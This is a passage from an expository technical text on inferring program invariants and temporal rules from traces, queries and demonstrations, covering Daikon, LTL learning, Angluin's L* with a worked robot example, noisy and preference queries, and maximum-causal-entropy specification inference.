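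The stack, the smallest of the three programs, had the highest error rate. Neither the students' grades nor their programming experience predicted how well they did, though with at most seven students per class at each university, the study could have missed moderate effects. Many of the invariants that fooled nearly everyone had rare exceptions. For example, Daikon reported that reading the top of the stack returns null exactly when the stack is empty. This sounds right, but it fails if somebody has put a null on the stack.

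Judging intentions would have been harder still. Staats and colleagues told the students to treat the program as correct, so the students only had to work out what it does. The researchers also removed all preconditions, which restrict the inputs a procedure may receive, because these depend on the programmer's intentions, which a tester can't know.

### Rules about order

Most of Daikon's templates describe a single moment, but many rules that people follow concern order, such as "close every file you open". In *Mining Specifications* (2002), Glenn Ammons, Rastislav Bodík and James Larus named the search for such rules "specification mining". They recorded how programs used a library, summarised the frequent patterns of calls as a finite automaton, and dropped rare transitions. They assumed that a working program has few enough bugs that its common behaviour is mostly correct.

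Unlike Daikon's third step, dropping rare transitions protects the learner from an occasional faulty run. But it can also remove a legitimate use of the library that programs seldom need, and a mistake that many programmers make still becomes part of the rule.

Like Daikon, other miners fill in templates, but their templates are formulas about time. A common template is the response pattern G(a → F b), meaning every *a* is eventually followed by a *b*. The 2007 Daikon paper mentions Perracotta, a tool that looks for stricter versions of this pattern. Texada, which Caroline Lemieux and colleagues presented in 2015, accepts any LTL formula as a template and finds which ways of filling it in fit a set of traces. With 20 kinds of event, there are 380 ways to fill in the response pattern with two different events, so a program can try them all.

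A template can fit for uninteresting reasons. "Whenever the robot touches water, it eventually dries off" holds in every run that avoids water, so a miner should count how often the robot touched water before reporting the rule. The environment can also make a rule hold. If the only route to the recharging tile crosses a drying tile, every run satisfies "never recharge before visiting a drying tile". A miner would report this rule even if the user only wants wet robots to dry off.

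Templates also avoid the computational difficulty of fitting a small LTL formula to labelled traces, the problem that Mascle and colleagues studied. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) show in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* that this problem is NP-complete if the formula may contain any number of binary operators, which join two formulas, as "and" and "until" do. This holds whichever binary operators the learner may use. If their number has a fixed limit, LTL formulas can be learned in polynomial time. Every template contains a fixed number of binary operators, so a template miner faces only the polynomial-time case, but it can't find a rule that fits none of its templates.

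### Learning LTL from acceptable traces alone

Without templates, a learner biased toward short formulas can return the formula "true", just as a learner biased toward small automata returns the machine that accepts everything. Searching for the narrowest formula instead produces a long one that accepts only the recorded traces.

*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) combines the two preferences. The user sets a maximum formula size, counted as the number of distinct subformulas. The learner then looks for a formula that fits the limit and accepts all the examples, where no strictly narrower formula does both.

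Several formulas can meet this condition. Suppose the robot's traces are *water, drying, recharge* and *drying, recharge*, and the maximum size is two. F(recharge), which requires the robot to recharge, and F(drying), which requires it to visit a drying tile, both fit. No formula of size two that fits is narrower than either, so the learner returns whichever it reaches. With a larger maximum size, the formula could require both, but it could also include further conditions that the user may not care about.

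The search starts from the formula "true". At each step, a solver proposes another formula within the size limit that accepts all the examples. If the proposal is narrower than the current formula, it becomes the current formula. Otherwise the learner constructs a trace that the proposal accepts and the current formula rejects, and treats it as a negative example from then on. This excludes the proposal without excluding any formula narrower than the current one. These negative examples only steer the search, since nobody has judged the traces unacceptable.

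To guarantee the result, the solver would have to consider traces of up to 2^(2^(n+1)) steps for formulas of size *n*. Roy and colleagues limited *n* to ten, but even then this number has more than 600 digits. They instead considered traces of at most eight steps and gave up the guarantee.

They tested the method on 12 common LTL patterns, using 10,000 acceptable ten-step traces for each. In five cases the learned formula permitted nothing that the true rule forbade. A slower variant, which relied entirely on constructed examples, achieved this in three cases. In the remaining cases the learned formula permitted some forbidden behaviour, even though it was supposed to be as narrow as possible. Permitting nothing forbidden is also a lenient standard, because a formula can meet it while forbidding much of what the user would accept.

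The method also found formulas in 10,000 traces from a simulated drone. One was "whenever the drone changes its yaw angle, it also changes its roll angle". A designer might have required this, but an aircraft that banks to turn would produce the same pattern without that requirement.

### Traces that may contain errors

All these methods depend on accurate recordings. Fahim and colleagues' method lets the learner replace each recorded trace with a similar one. It measures similarity by Hamming distance, the number of yes-or-no values that differ between two traces. A trace with ten moments and three propositions contains 30 such values, so it has 31 possible versions if at most one value may be wrong, and 31,931 if up to four may be wrong. In their tests, the learner could also ignore a fraction of the traces, up to a quarter in some tests.

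In four tests, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next moment. The method never recovered it. In three of the four tests it learned that the air conditioning may be on only while the room is occupied. That rule would let a building leave its occupants in the heat, and it would forbid cooling a room before they arrive. Six further tests used common LTL patterns, and again none of the learned formulas had the same meaning as the true one:

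| True rule | Learned rule | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| G(not p) | not p | Only the first moment matters |
| F p | p | p must hold at the first moment |
| G(q → G p) | G(q → p) | p may stop once q has stopped |
| F q → (p U q) | p U q | q must now happen |
| F q → (not p U q) | not p U q | q must now happen |
| (G not p) or F(p and F q) | (q → p) U p | p must now happen, but q need not follow |

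Fahim and colleagues point out that their formulas are generally closer to the true rule than those of an older method, which often lost the rule's temporal part. Their learner is slower, taking between 4 and 73 seconds per formula in all but one trivial case, while the older one never took more than about eight. It can still learn a wrong formula, partly because it always chooses the smallest one that fits well enough. Letting it alter some traces and ignore others makes it easier for a small, wrong formula to fit.

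### Language models as a source of candidates

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to propose invariants. A language model can use variable names, comments and its knowledge of similar programs, none of which appear in a trace of values. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (2026) describes Oca, a tool that replaces Daikon's templates with a language model but still discards candidates that fail on recorded runs. Of the invariants that remained, 28% called a method specific to the project and 5% related more than three variables, which Daikon's templates can't express.

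The researchers checked samples of both tools' output by hand and found that 18% of Oca's invariants and 76% of Daikon's held in the recorded runs but not in general. Tests generated from Oca's invariants exposed 9 of 25 real bugs, while tests from Daikon's exposed 4. Oca also took about a fifth of the time.

Daikon's error rate depends heavily on the program and on how varied its tests are, so the 76% is not a fixed rate. Staats and colleagues found at most 35% of Daikon's invariants incorrect, and they cite a study of Eiffel programs in which the average was 10% with large test suites.

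*SemLoc* (2026) compares how well the two kinds of invariant locate bugs. Conditions written by language models ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of programs, compared with 3.8% for Daikon's invariants, although Daikon produced 23 times as many. The comparison favours the language models because they were given the failing tests, whereas Daikon was given only passing runs. But adding Daikon's invariants to the models' conditions made the results worse, because the extra invariants raised alarms far from the bug.

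A language model can thus help with a weakness that more runs would not fix, because it contains some information about what programmers usually want. But if a programmer deliberately departs from common practice, the model may wrongly propose the usual rule as the programmer's intention. Test runs will refute that rule only if they include a case where it differs from the programmer's own.

### What a proof adds

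Unlike test runs, a static checker can prove that a condition holds for every input, by analysing the program's text. Nimmer and Ernst (2002) gave Daikon's output to such a checker and found that even small test suites produced nearly everything the checker needed. According to the 2007 paper, the checker could prove over 95% of the invariants.

A proof about a loop typically has three parts. In the summing program, let *i* be the number of elements added so far. The invariant is that S equals the sum of the first *i* elements and that *i* is at most N. It holds at the start, when *i* and S are both 0. If it holds before a pass, it holds afterwards, because the pass adds the next element to S and increases *i* by one. When the loop stops, *i* equals N, so S is the sum of the whole array. Finding the invariant is often the hard part, and language models now also propose candidates. *LLM For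 Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) examines how well the models generate and repair invariants, and *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) uses feedback on specific reasoning mistakes to improve the proposals.

Such a proof removes the doubt about untested inputs, but it doesn't establish what the programmer intended. Suppose a payroll program should pay extra for overtime, but its author forgot to include this. A checker could prove that pay always equals hours times the hourly rate, and it would refute the overtime rule the author intended. The proof for the summing program is evidence of intent only because someone stated in advance that S should end up as the sum. If Daikon had inferred that goal from the runs, the proof would show only that the program always computes the sum, as it did in the tests.

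Even this kind of proof is unavailable for human behaviour, because an observer has no program text to analyse. But the observer can ask the person about cases the recordings don't cover, such as whether a null belongs on the stack.

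## Angluin's L* algorithm for finding a rule by asking questions

The L* algorithm learns a finite automaton by asking a teacher questions. Dana Angluin published it in 1987, in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, and most later methods for learning automata from queries are based on it. A learner that only watches may never see the run that would correct its guess, but L* can ask about that run.

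The teacher answers membership queries and equivalence queries. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the teacher gives a counterexample, a trace that the automaton misclassifies. Angluin called such a teacher "minimally adequate".

### The observation table

L* distinguishes states the way a characteristic sample does. Two traces need different states if some continuation is acceptable after one but not after the other. The smallest automaton for a rule has one state for each group of traces that no continuation separates.

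L* can't try every continuation, so it starts with one and adds more as needed. It records the teacher's answers in an observation table, whose rows are traces and whose columns are continuations, or suffixes. Each cell holds the answer for its row's trace followed by its column's suffix. The upper rows are traces that represent states, and the lower rows are their one-event extensions, which show where each event leads.

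Two rows match if they have the same verdict in every column. Before the learner makes a guess, it checks that the table has two properties:

- **Closedness.** Every lower row matches some upper row. If one doesn't, an event leads to a state that the upper part lacks, so the learner moves that row to the upper part.
- **Consistency.** If two upper rows match, adding the same event to both traces gives rows that also match. If it doesn't, the two traces belong to different states, and the learner adds a suffix that separates them.

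The learner then builds an automaton with one state for each distinct row in the upper part of the table. An event leads from a trace's row to the row of the trace extended by that event, and a state is accepting if its trace is acceptable. If the teacher rejects this automaton, the learner adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper part and continues.

### A full run on "never recharge while wet"

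Let *w* stand for touching water, *d* for drying off and *r* for recharging. The robot starts dry. L* begins with the empty trace as its only upper row and the empty suffix as its only column, so it asks about four traces:

| Part | Trace | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | (empty) | yes |
| Lower | *w* | yes |
| Lower | *d* | yes |
| Lower | *r* | yes |

All four rows match, so the table is closed and consistent, and the learner's first guess is a one-state automaton that accepts everything. The teacher rejects it with the counterexample *wr*.

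The learner now adds *w* and *wr* to the upper part, and their extensions to the lower part. It asks about five new traces. The teacher accepts *ww* and *wd* but rejects *wrw*, *wrd* and *wrr*. The table is still closed, but it is no longer consistent. The rows for the empty trace and for *w* match, since both traces are acceptable. But if the learner adds *r* to each, it gets *r*, which is acceptable, and *wr*, which isn't. The learner therefore adds *r* as a second suffix and asks seven more questions to fill the new column:

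| Part | Trace | Empty suffix | Suffix *r* | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | (empty) | yes | yes | dry |
| Upper | *w* | yes | no | wet |
| Upper | *wr* | no | no | failed |
| Lower | *d* | yes | yes | dry |
| Lower | *r* | yes | yes | dry |
| Lower | *ww* | yes | no | wet |
| Lower | *wd* | yes | yes | dry |
| Lower | *wrw* | no | no | failed |
| Lower | *wrd* | no | no | failed |
| Lower | *wrr* | no | no | failed |

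Every lower row now matches an upper row, and the three upper rows all differ, so the table is closed and consistent. In the resulting automaton, water takes the robot from *dry* to *wet*, drying takes it back, and recharging in the *wet* state takes it to *failed*, which it can't leave. The teacher confirms this automaton in the second equivalence query.

The final table has 20 cells but only 17 distinct traces. For example, *w* with the suffix *r* is the same trace as *wr* with the empty suffix. The learner already had the verdict on *wr* from the counterexample, so it asked membership queries only for the other 16.

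The learner could have asked fewer questions by using the fact that nothing later in a trace can undo a violation. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) describes a shortcut in which the learner marks every extension of an unacceptable trace as unacceptable without asking. Six of the 17 traces extend *wr*, so ten questions would have been enough. The shortcut works for rules that only forbid things, but it would fail for "eventually recharge", because an unacceptable trace becomes acceptable when the robot recharges.

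### How many questions L* needs

Suppose the smallest automaton for the rule has *n* states. Two rows differ only if the rule accepts one trace and rejects the other when the same continuation is added to both. Such traces must lead to different states, so the table never has more than *n* different rows. Each guess is the only automaton of its size or smaller that fits the table, so the next guess after a counterexample must have more states. The teacher can therefore give at most *n* − 1 counterexamples before the learner finds the right automaton.

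The number of membership queries is also moderate. Each counterexample adds at most *m* traces to the upper part, and each new suffix increases the number of different rows. The table therefore has at most (*k* + 1)(*n* + *m*(*n* − 1)) rows and *n* columns. For the drying rule, this allows 84 cells, and the learner used 20. Angluin (1988) states the general result in *Queries and Concept Learning* that L* identifies the rule exactly in time polynomial in *n* and *m*.

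Long counterexamples require many questions because L* adds every beginning of the counterexample to the table. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found a method that needs fewer. The learner cuts the counterexample at some point, replaces the first part with the short trace that represents the state its guess had reached by then, and asks for the verdict on the result. A cut at the start gives the true verdict and a cut at the end gives the one the learner wrongly guessed, so the verdict must change somewhere in between. The rest of the counterexample after that point is a suffix that separates two traces the learner had wrongly merged. Binary search finds such a point in about ten questions for a counterexample of 1,000 events.

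*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) presented L#, which replaces the table with a tree of everything the learner has observed. Two points in the tree are "apart" if the same continuation has produced different results after each. The learner only asks questions that extend the tree or establish that two points are apart, which avoids the redundant questions that filling a table can require. L# needs on the order of *kn*² + *n* log *m* queries, which equals the best earlier bound. In tests on bank cards and network protocols with up to 66 states, it used between *kn* and 4*kn* queries, not counting those that tested its guesses. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) analysed L# in the proof assistant Agda and gave an upper bound that depends only on what the teacher's answers mean and not on the hidden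 automaton.

These bounds depend on the number of states, which can be large even for a rule that is easy to describe. The rule "the tenth event from the end was drying" needs 1,024 states, because the automaton has to track which of the last ten events were drying. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) measures rules by the length of a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in strings. By that measure, no efficient method can learn every rule from random labelled examples and membership queries, if certain problems in cryptography and logic are as hard as researchers believe.

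### Why membership queries can't confirm a guess

Suppose the user's rule is really "never recharge while wet, and never recharge more than twice". This user would give the same answers about all 17 traces, since none of the acceptable ones contains more than two recharges. Only the last equivalence query would reveal the difference, for example through the counterexample *rrr*.

More membership queries would exclude this rule but not every rule like it, since infinitely many automata fit any finite set of labelled traces.

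A limit on the number of states removes this problem in principle. Two different rules whose automata have at most *n* states disagree on some trace of at most 2*n* − 2 events. A learner given the limit can therefore ask about every trace up to that length and identify the rule with certainty. With three kinds of event, this takes 121 questions if the limit is three states and 88,573 if it is six.

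A cleverer choice of questions can't always avoid such growth. Angluin considers rules that accept a single trace of *n* events, like the code of a lock, with two possible events at each step. An automaton with *n* + 2 states can express any of these rules. A hostile teacher can answer "no" to each trace in turn until only one is left, so the learner may need 2^*n* − 1 questions. For a code of 20 events, that is 1,048,575 questions about an automaton with 22 states. If the learner instead makes an ordinary equivalence query, guessing that nothing is acceptable, the teacher must return the code itself as the counterexample. The counterexample is essential, because the same lower bound holds if the teacher answers equivalence queries with only "yes" or "no".

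A learner can need far fewer queries than the worst case. Roy and Huang limit the class to formulas up to a given size and guarantee only that the number of queries after the initial sample is less than the number of different rules in the class. For their largest rules, the class contained up to 5.1 million formulas, but the learner needed only 21 labelled traces on average and never more than 32. The average is close to what it would need if every answer halved the list of remaining formulas.

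### Can a person play the teacher?

Equivalence queries are hard for a person to answer, so some learners avoid them. Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect a domain expert to answer them correctly.

Angluin considered membership queries more realistic, but noted that they can be hard to pose. To ask a doctor about a particular kind of tumour, a learner would have to produce a convincing artificial X-ray with exactly the right features. A robot can pose such queries more easily, by describing a run in words or showing it in simulation.

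Some of the traces are also strange to ask a person about. In the run above, L* asked about *wrdr*, in which the robot recharges while wet, dries off and recharges again. The correct answer is "no", because the first recharge already broke the rule. A user who thought only about the last recharge might say "yes". The row for *wrd* would then not match any upper row, and the learner would add a fourth state in which drying off makes up for the earlier violation.

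People may also have no answer to a question. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) adapts automata learning to a teacher with gaps in its knowledge. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a language model as the teacher and let it answer "unsure". If L* counted "unsure" as "no", it would learn prohibitions that nobody intended.

In most applications, the teacher is software or hardware. Engineers have used L* and its successors to find bugs in security protocols and to reconstruct the interfaces of old components. A membership query then means testing the system, which is usually quick and reliable, but the system can't answer equivalence queries. Vaandrager and colleagues cite a study of 202 components at the chip-equipment maker ASML, in which learning succeeded within the time limit for 134. The main obstacle was checking whether a guess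 was right.

### Random tests in place of equivalence queries

Angluin's learner can replace an equivalence query by drawing traces at random, asking the teacher to classify each one, and comparing the answers with its guess. Any trace on which they disagree serves as a counterexample. If there are no disagreements, the learner stops.

The number of tests depends on two settings. The first, ε, is the largest error rate that the user will tolerate, and the second, δ, is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. A guess with an error rate above ε passes *q* independent tests with probability below (1 − ε)^*q*. For the *i*-th guess, the learner uses

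*q* = (ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2) / ε

tests, rounded up. This makes the chance of wrongly accepting that guess less than δ/2^*i*. Over all the guesses these chances add up to less than δ. If ε is 1% and δ is 5%, the learner needs 369 tests for its first guess and 439 for its second.

The result is "probably approximately correct": with probability at least 95%, the final automaton misclassifies at most 1% of traces drawn from the distribution that supplied the tests. Suppose the robot gets wet so seldom that only one test trace in 1,000 contains a recharge while wet. The first guess, which accepts everything, then has an error rate of 0.1% and passes all 369 tests with probability 0.999^369, or about 69%. The learner would most likely stop there, with an automaton that meets the 1% error bound but omits the rule entirely.

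Roy and Huang saw this effect when they used random tests to check rules found by a faster version of their learner, which compares its guess with only three rivals at a time and sometimes stops too early. When any sequence of events was possible, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong rules. When traces had to come from random behaviour in a simulated environment, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong rules, and 300 tests exposed 21. Random behaviour hardly ever reached the situations that mattered, and the undetected rules had estimated error rates of at most 0.2%. A learner that searches for a trace on which two candidate rules disagree doesn't have this weakness, though it can do so only for rules in its class.

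### Wrong answers

L* treats every answer as correct, so one wrong answer can change the automaton. Suppose the user in the worked example mistakenly rejects *dr*, in which a dry robot dries off and recharges. The row for *d* becomes "yes, no", which matches the row for *w*, so the learner concludes that drying off makes a dry robot wet. The table is still closed and consistent, so nothing in it reveals the mistake.

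Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in _Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise_, measured the combined effect of such errors. They generated random automata, mostly with 20 to 60 states, and a simulated teacher that gave the wrong verdict on a small random fraction of traces. The errors were persistent, so asking about the same trace again produced the same wrong verdict. The learner was a more efficient version of L* that used random tests and stopped after at most 250 guesses.

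| Teacher's error rate | Error rate of the learned automaton |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

The learner filtered out most of the teacher's errors when the error rate was below about one in 400, but at higher rates the learned automaton was less accurate than the teacher. A person might well make mistakes more often than that, but would also face far fewer questions. The experiment's settings allowed up to 1,199 random tests for the first guess alone, whereas the drying rule took 16 membership queries.

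Systematic errors were worse. In another experiment, the teacher wrongly accepted any trace on which a running count fell to zero or below. When this affected about 0.25% of traces, the learned automaton was wrong on about 0.4% and was closer to the faulty teacher than to the true rule. Even when such errors were much rarer, the learner was less accurate than the teacher. A person who consistently misunderstands a type of trace also makes patterned errors, and the learner cannot distinguish that pattern from part of the rule.

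When errors are independent, the usual remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Someone who answers one question in ten wrongly would get all 16 questions about the drying rule right only 19% of the time. Asking each question three times raises this to about 63%, and asking five times raises it to 87% but requires 80 questions. Repetition doesn't correct a persistent misunderstanding, and people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them.

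*Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) reduces the need to repeat questions. Its method stores all answers in a tree outside the learner. When a new answer contradicts an old one, the method keeps either the more recent or the more frequent answer. It then restarts the learner from the stored answers, so nobody has to answer those questions again. In simulations based on more than 30 realistic systems, it found the correct model in 95.5% of cases, compared with 79.5% for the standard method. Keeping the most recent answer also suits a target that changes during learning, as a person's aims may.

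The method can correct only errors that produce a contradiction. The systems in these tests return an output after every event, so two traces that begin the same way should have the same outputs for that part, and a mismatch reveals an error. A person who gives one verdict on each whole trace provides no such check. Any finite set of verdicts on different traces fits some finite automaton, so a wrong answer produces no contradiction unless the learner repeats the question or restricts its rule class.

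Wrong advice can do as much harm as wrong verdicts. In Roy and Huang's 2026 tests, the simulated user sometimes gave a false hint about the rule. This was harmless when the learner used the hint only to decide which candidates to compare first. When the learner used a false hint about the type of rule to narrow its search, it found the right rule in only 74 of 100 runs on unrestricted traces and 43 of 80 runs in simulated environments. It widened the search only if no remaining candidate fit the verdicts, and often a wrong candidate fit them. Roy and Huang leave human users and mistaken verdicts to future work.

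### Asking which of two traces is better

A learner can ask about things other than acceptability, such as how likely a demonstrator is to choose each action or which of two runs a person prefers. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) combine preference queries with membership queries, arguing that people find comparisons easier and make fewer mistakes in them. Two of the three studies they cite compared rankings with rating scales, one of them for medical images, and these tasks differ considerably from judging whether a robot's run breaks a rule.

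In a preference query, the teacher may prefer either trace, rank them equally or call them incomparable. The method requires preferences to respect the rule, meaning that if the teacher ranks trace *y* at least as high as trace *x*, and *x* is acceptable, then *y* must be acceptable too. A teacher who prefers a fast run that breaks the rule to a slow one that follows it would violate this condition. The teacher must therefore put the rule before speed, comfort and everything else when comparing runs.

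Under this condition, a preference for *y* excludes one of the four possible pairs of verdicts, that *x* is acceptable and *y* isn't. A membership query about either trace would exclude two. An answer of "incomparable" excludes none. Preferences alone can't identify the rule, because any set of preferences fits both "everything is acceptable" and "nothing is acceptable". But they can greatly reduce the number of membership queries needed. If a user can rank 1,000 traces from worst to best, the learner can use binary search to find where they become acceptable with about ten membership queries.

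Since the usefulness of the comparisons isn't known in advance, the learner estimates how many candidate rules each question would eliminate and weighs this against a penalty for asking it. The user sets the penalty for a membership query relative to that for a comparison. The learner also tracks which kind of question has worked well so far. It still relies on equivalence queries when learning automata.

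Shah and colleagues tested the new method on the drying rule, for a robot that already knew to avoid lava and to recharge. A version of L* needed 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries. When a membership query was given four times the weight of a comparison, the new method needed fewer than 11 membership queries but more questions overall. As that weight increased, the new method replaced each membership query with about two comparisons.

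The exchange was less favourable for some of the Tomita languages, seven small automata that researchers often use as a benchmark. These are the results for three of them when a membership query cost eight times as much as a comparison:

| Language | Membership queries without comparisons | Membership queries with comparisons | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 |
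| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 |

For language 5, comparisons cut the total effort of answering these questions by more than half. For languages 4 and 7, the total was higher than with membership queries alone, even at this level of effort per comparison. Comparisons would have to take even less effort, or be considerably more reliable, to be worth using there.

A program gave all the answers in these experiments. For the robot task, it generated random preferences that satisfied the condition, with about a tenth of the pairs incomparable. For the Tomita languages, Shah and colleagues designed the preferences by hand to be informative. For example, the program ranked an unacceptable trace higher if it took longer to go irreparably wrong. Real users might give less helpful answers.

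Comparisons reveal some mistakes. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one answer must be wrong. The same is true if they prefer a trace they have rejected to one they have accepted. The method finds a set of answers that can't all be true, drops them and asks more questions. As the simulated error rate rose, it dropped more answers and needed more queries to learn the rule.

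## Inferring a robot's task from two demonstrations

The routes a demonstrator could have taken but didn't are evidence about the rule. In one demonstration from the 2021 paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the robot tries to move left, slips into water, and detours to a drying tile before heading for a recharging tile. A robot whose only rule was "recharge and avoid lava" would have gone straight from the water to the recharging tile.

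To use this kind of evidence, the observer needs a model of how likely a demonstrator with a given rule is to take each route. The models below all assume that demonstrators choose their moves to satisfy the rule and mostly succeed, though people don't always behave like that.

### Spreading probability over the acceptable routes

On a grid without wind, a demonstrator might have *N* possible routes, *k* of which satisfy the rule, and succeed with probability *p*. These numbers don't determine how likely each route is. The principle of maximum entropy selects the distribution with the largest entropy, −Σ *P* ln *P*, because it adds the fewest further assumptions. Favouring some acceptable routes over others would lower the entropy without changing the success rate. Each acceptable route therefore gets probability *p*/*k*, and each of the others gets (1 − *p*)/(*N* − *k*).

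Let *p* be 0.8 and *N* be 100. If ten routes satisfy the rule, each has probability 0.08. If a stricter rule allows only two of those ten, each of the two has probability 0.4. A demonstration that follows one of these two routes therefore favours the stricter rule by five to one, and a second such demonstration raises this to 25 to one. But if a third demonstration follows one of the eight routes that only the looser rule allows, its probability is 0.08 under the looser rule and 0.2/98, or about 0.002, under the stricter one. The third demonstration therefore favours the looser rule by about 39 to one, which outweighs the first two.

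This resembles the subset principle, except that the preference for narrow rules is now a matter of degree and a single mistake by the demonstrator doesn't eliminate the right rule. Like the subset principle, it favours memorising the demonstrations, because a rule that allows only the demonstrated route gives that route a probability of 0.8, more than any sensible rule would. The learner needs something else to prevent this, such as a small rule class or a preference for simple rules.

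### Comparing the demonstrator with random action

In the 2017 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues extend this model to environments with chance events, where some routes are more likely than others even if the agent picks its moves at random. Let *a* be the fraction of demonstrations that satisfy a rule and *b* the fraction of random runs that do. The model multiplies each route's probability under random action by *a*/*b* if the route satisfies the rule, or by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) if it doesn't. If ten of 100 equally likely routes satisfy the rule and *a* = 0.8, each of those ten has probability 0.01 × 0.8/0.1 = 0.08, as before.

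For *n* demonstrations, the log-likelihood of the rule, leaving out a term that is the same for every rule, is

*n* × [*a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))].

The expression in square brackets measures how much the demonstrator's success rate differs from that of random action. If all five demonstrations satisfy an easy rule that half of all random runs also satisfy, the rule's score is 5 ln 2, or about 3.5. If only four of the five satisfy a harder rule that one random run in ten satisfies, the harder rule still scores 6.8 and is about 28 times as likely. The demonstrator's apparent failure lowers the harder rule's score, but the four successes raise it by more because random action would rarely produce them.

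A rule and its opposite get the same score, because consistently failing at something is as unlike random action as consistently succeeding. The method therefore excludes any rule that the demonstrations satisfy less often than random runs do.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if several nested rules accept the same demonstrations, the narrowest scores highest. Computing *b* is hard in general, so this result saves a lot of work. Their algorithm starts from the narrowest rules and works towards broader ones, computing *b* only when a rule accepts more demonstrations than each of the narrower rules directly below it.

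The test used a robot that already had rules for recharging and avoiding lava. A human operator gave five demonstrations of the additional drying rule, and the class contained 930 candidates, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava". The algorithm found the exact drying rule in about 95 seconds, computing *b* for 172 candidates. Much of this success was due to the class, which contained only short formulas built from a few fixed patterns. None of these formulas could simply list the five demonstrations.

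### Why wind calls for a different model

The 2017 model goes wrong when the agent can react to chance events. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut, which succeeds half the time because of the wind, or a detour, which always succeeds. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time overall, it must take the shortcut 20% of the time, since only the shortcut can fail.

The 2017 model gives a different answer because it reweights whole runs, including what the wind did in them. A lucky shortcut has half the weight of a detour, so the 90% splits into 30% for the lucky shortcut and 60% for the detour. The unlucky shortcut gets the remaining 10%. In this model, the robot therefore takes the shortcut 40% of the time and gets lucky on three shortcuts out of four, as if it could predict the wind.

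Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, correct this by maximising causal entropy, which measures only the uncertainty in the agent's choices given what has happened so far. The resulting policy comes from working backwards from the end of the run:

- A finished run has value λ if it satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't.
- The value *Q* of a move is the average value of the situations it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities.
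- The value *V* of a situation is the logarithm of the sum of e^*Q* over all available moves.
- The agent picks each move with probability e^(*Q* − *V*).

λ is the agent's "rationality coefficient". As it grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best move, so a program can search for the λ that produces the right success rate. In the example, the detour has value λ and the shortcut has value λ/2. Setting λ to about 2.77 makes the detour four times as likely as the shortcut, which gives the correct probabilities of 80% and 20%.

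Treating every possible history separately would make the calculation impractical. With four moves and two outcomes per move, a ten-step run can unfold in 8^10 ways, or about a billion. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia merge the many histories that lead to the same future as far as the rule is concerned, and skip the many choices that make no difference to it. For the full rule about lava, recharging and drying, this left a diagram of 577 nodes. They prove that the diagram grows only linearly with the length of the run.

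They then scored eight candidate rules on six demonstrations. One demonstration failed because the robot kept slipping and couldn't dry off within the ten steps allowed. The learner's input did not identify which demonstration had failed.

| Candidate rule | Log-likelihood compared with random action |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
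| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The full rule scored 12 units higher than the runner-up, which means the demonstrations are about 160,000 times as likely under the full rule. Some parts of the rule scored badly on their own. "Avoid lava" explained the demonstrations far worse than random action did, although adding it to the other two parts improved the score by 12. An agent that only wanted to avoid lava would have had little reason to go where these demonstrators went. A learner that tested each requirement separately could therefore reject a correct one.

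The causal model also worked with a single failed demonstration. The robot's task was to reach a recharging tile while avoiding lava, but wind prevented it from completing the task. The causal model gave the true rule more than three times the likelihood of either half of the rule alone or of no rule. The 2017 model ranked the true rule last, below random action.

These small tests compared eight candidate rules, all combinations of the three correct requirements, so the full rule only had to outscore rules that left out one or more of them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia left open how to choose which rules to score and how to set prior probabilities. They considered good priors essential for learning from only one or two demonstrations.

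### How DISS searches for an automaton

Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), the method of the 2021 paper, addresses both problems. It can search the class of all finite automata, which is infinite, and it prefers small ones. It gives each automaton an "energy" to be made as low as possible:

energy = size + θ × surprise.

The size is the length of a binary code for the automaton, and most of that code describes the transitions between states. The surprise is −ln of the probability of the demonstrations under the causal-entropy policy for that automaton. The weight θ was 1 in the experiments. Minimising the energy is the same as finding the most probable automaton given the demonstrations, if each extra unit of size reduces an automaton's prior probability by a fixed factor.

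An automaton can't be improved by small numerical adjustments, as a reward function can. DISS instead improves it by inventing labelled examples:

1. **Guess an automaton.** A solver lists the 20 smallest automata that fit the current labelled examples, and DISS picks one at random, favouring smaller ones. At the start there are no examples.
2. **Find the surprising choice.** A planner computes how an agent with this rule would behave. DISS compares this with what the demonstrator did and looks for points where another route should have been more attractive.
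3. **Conjecture a labelled path.** DISS picks a likely path that leaves the demonstration at such a point and reverses its label. If the current automaton accepts the path, DISS marks it as unacceptable.
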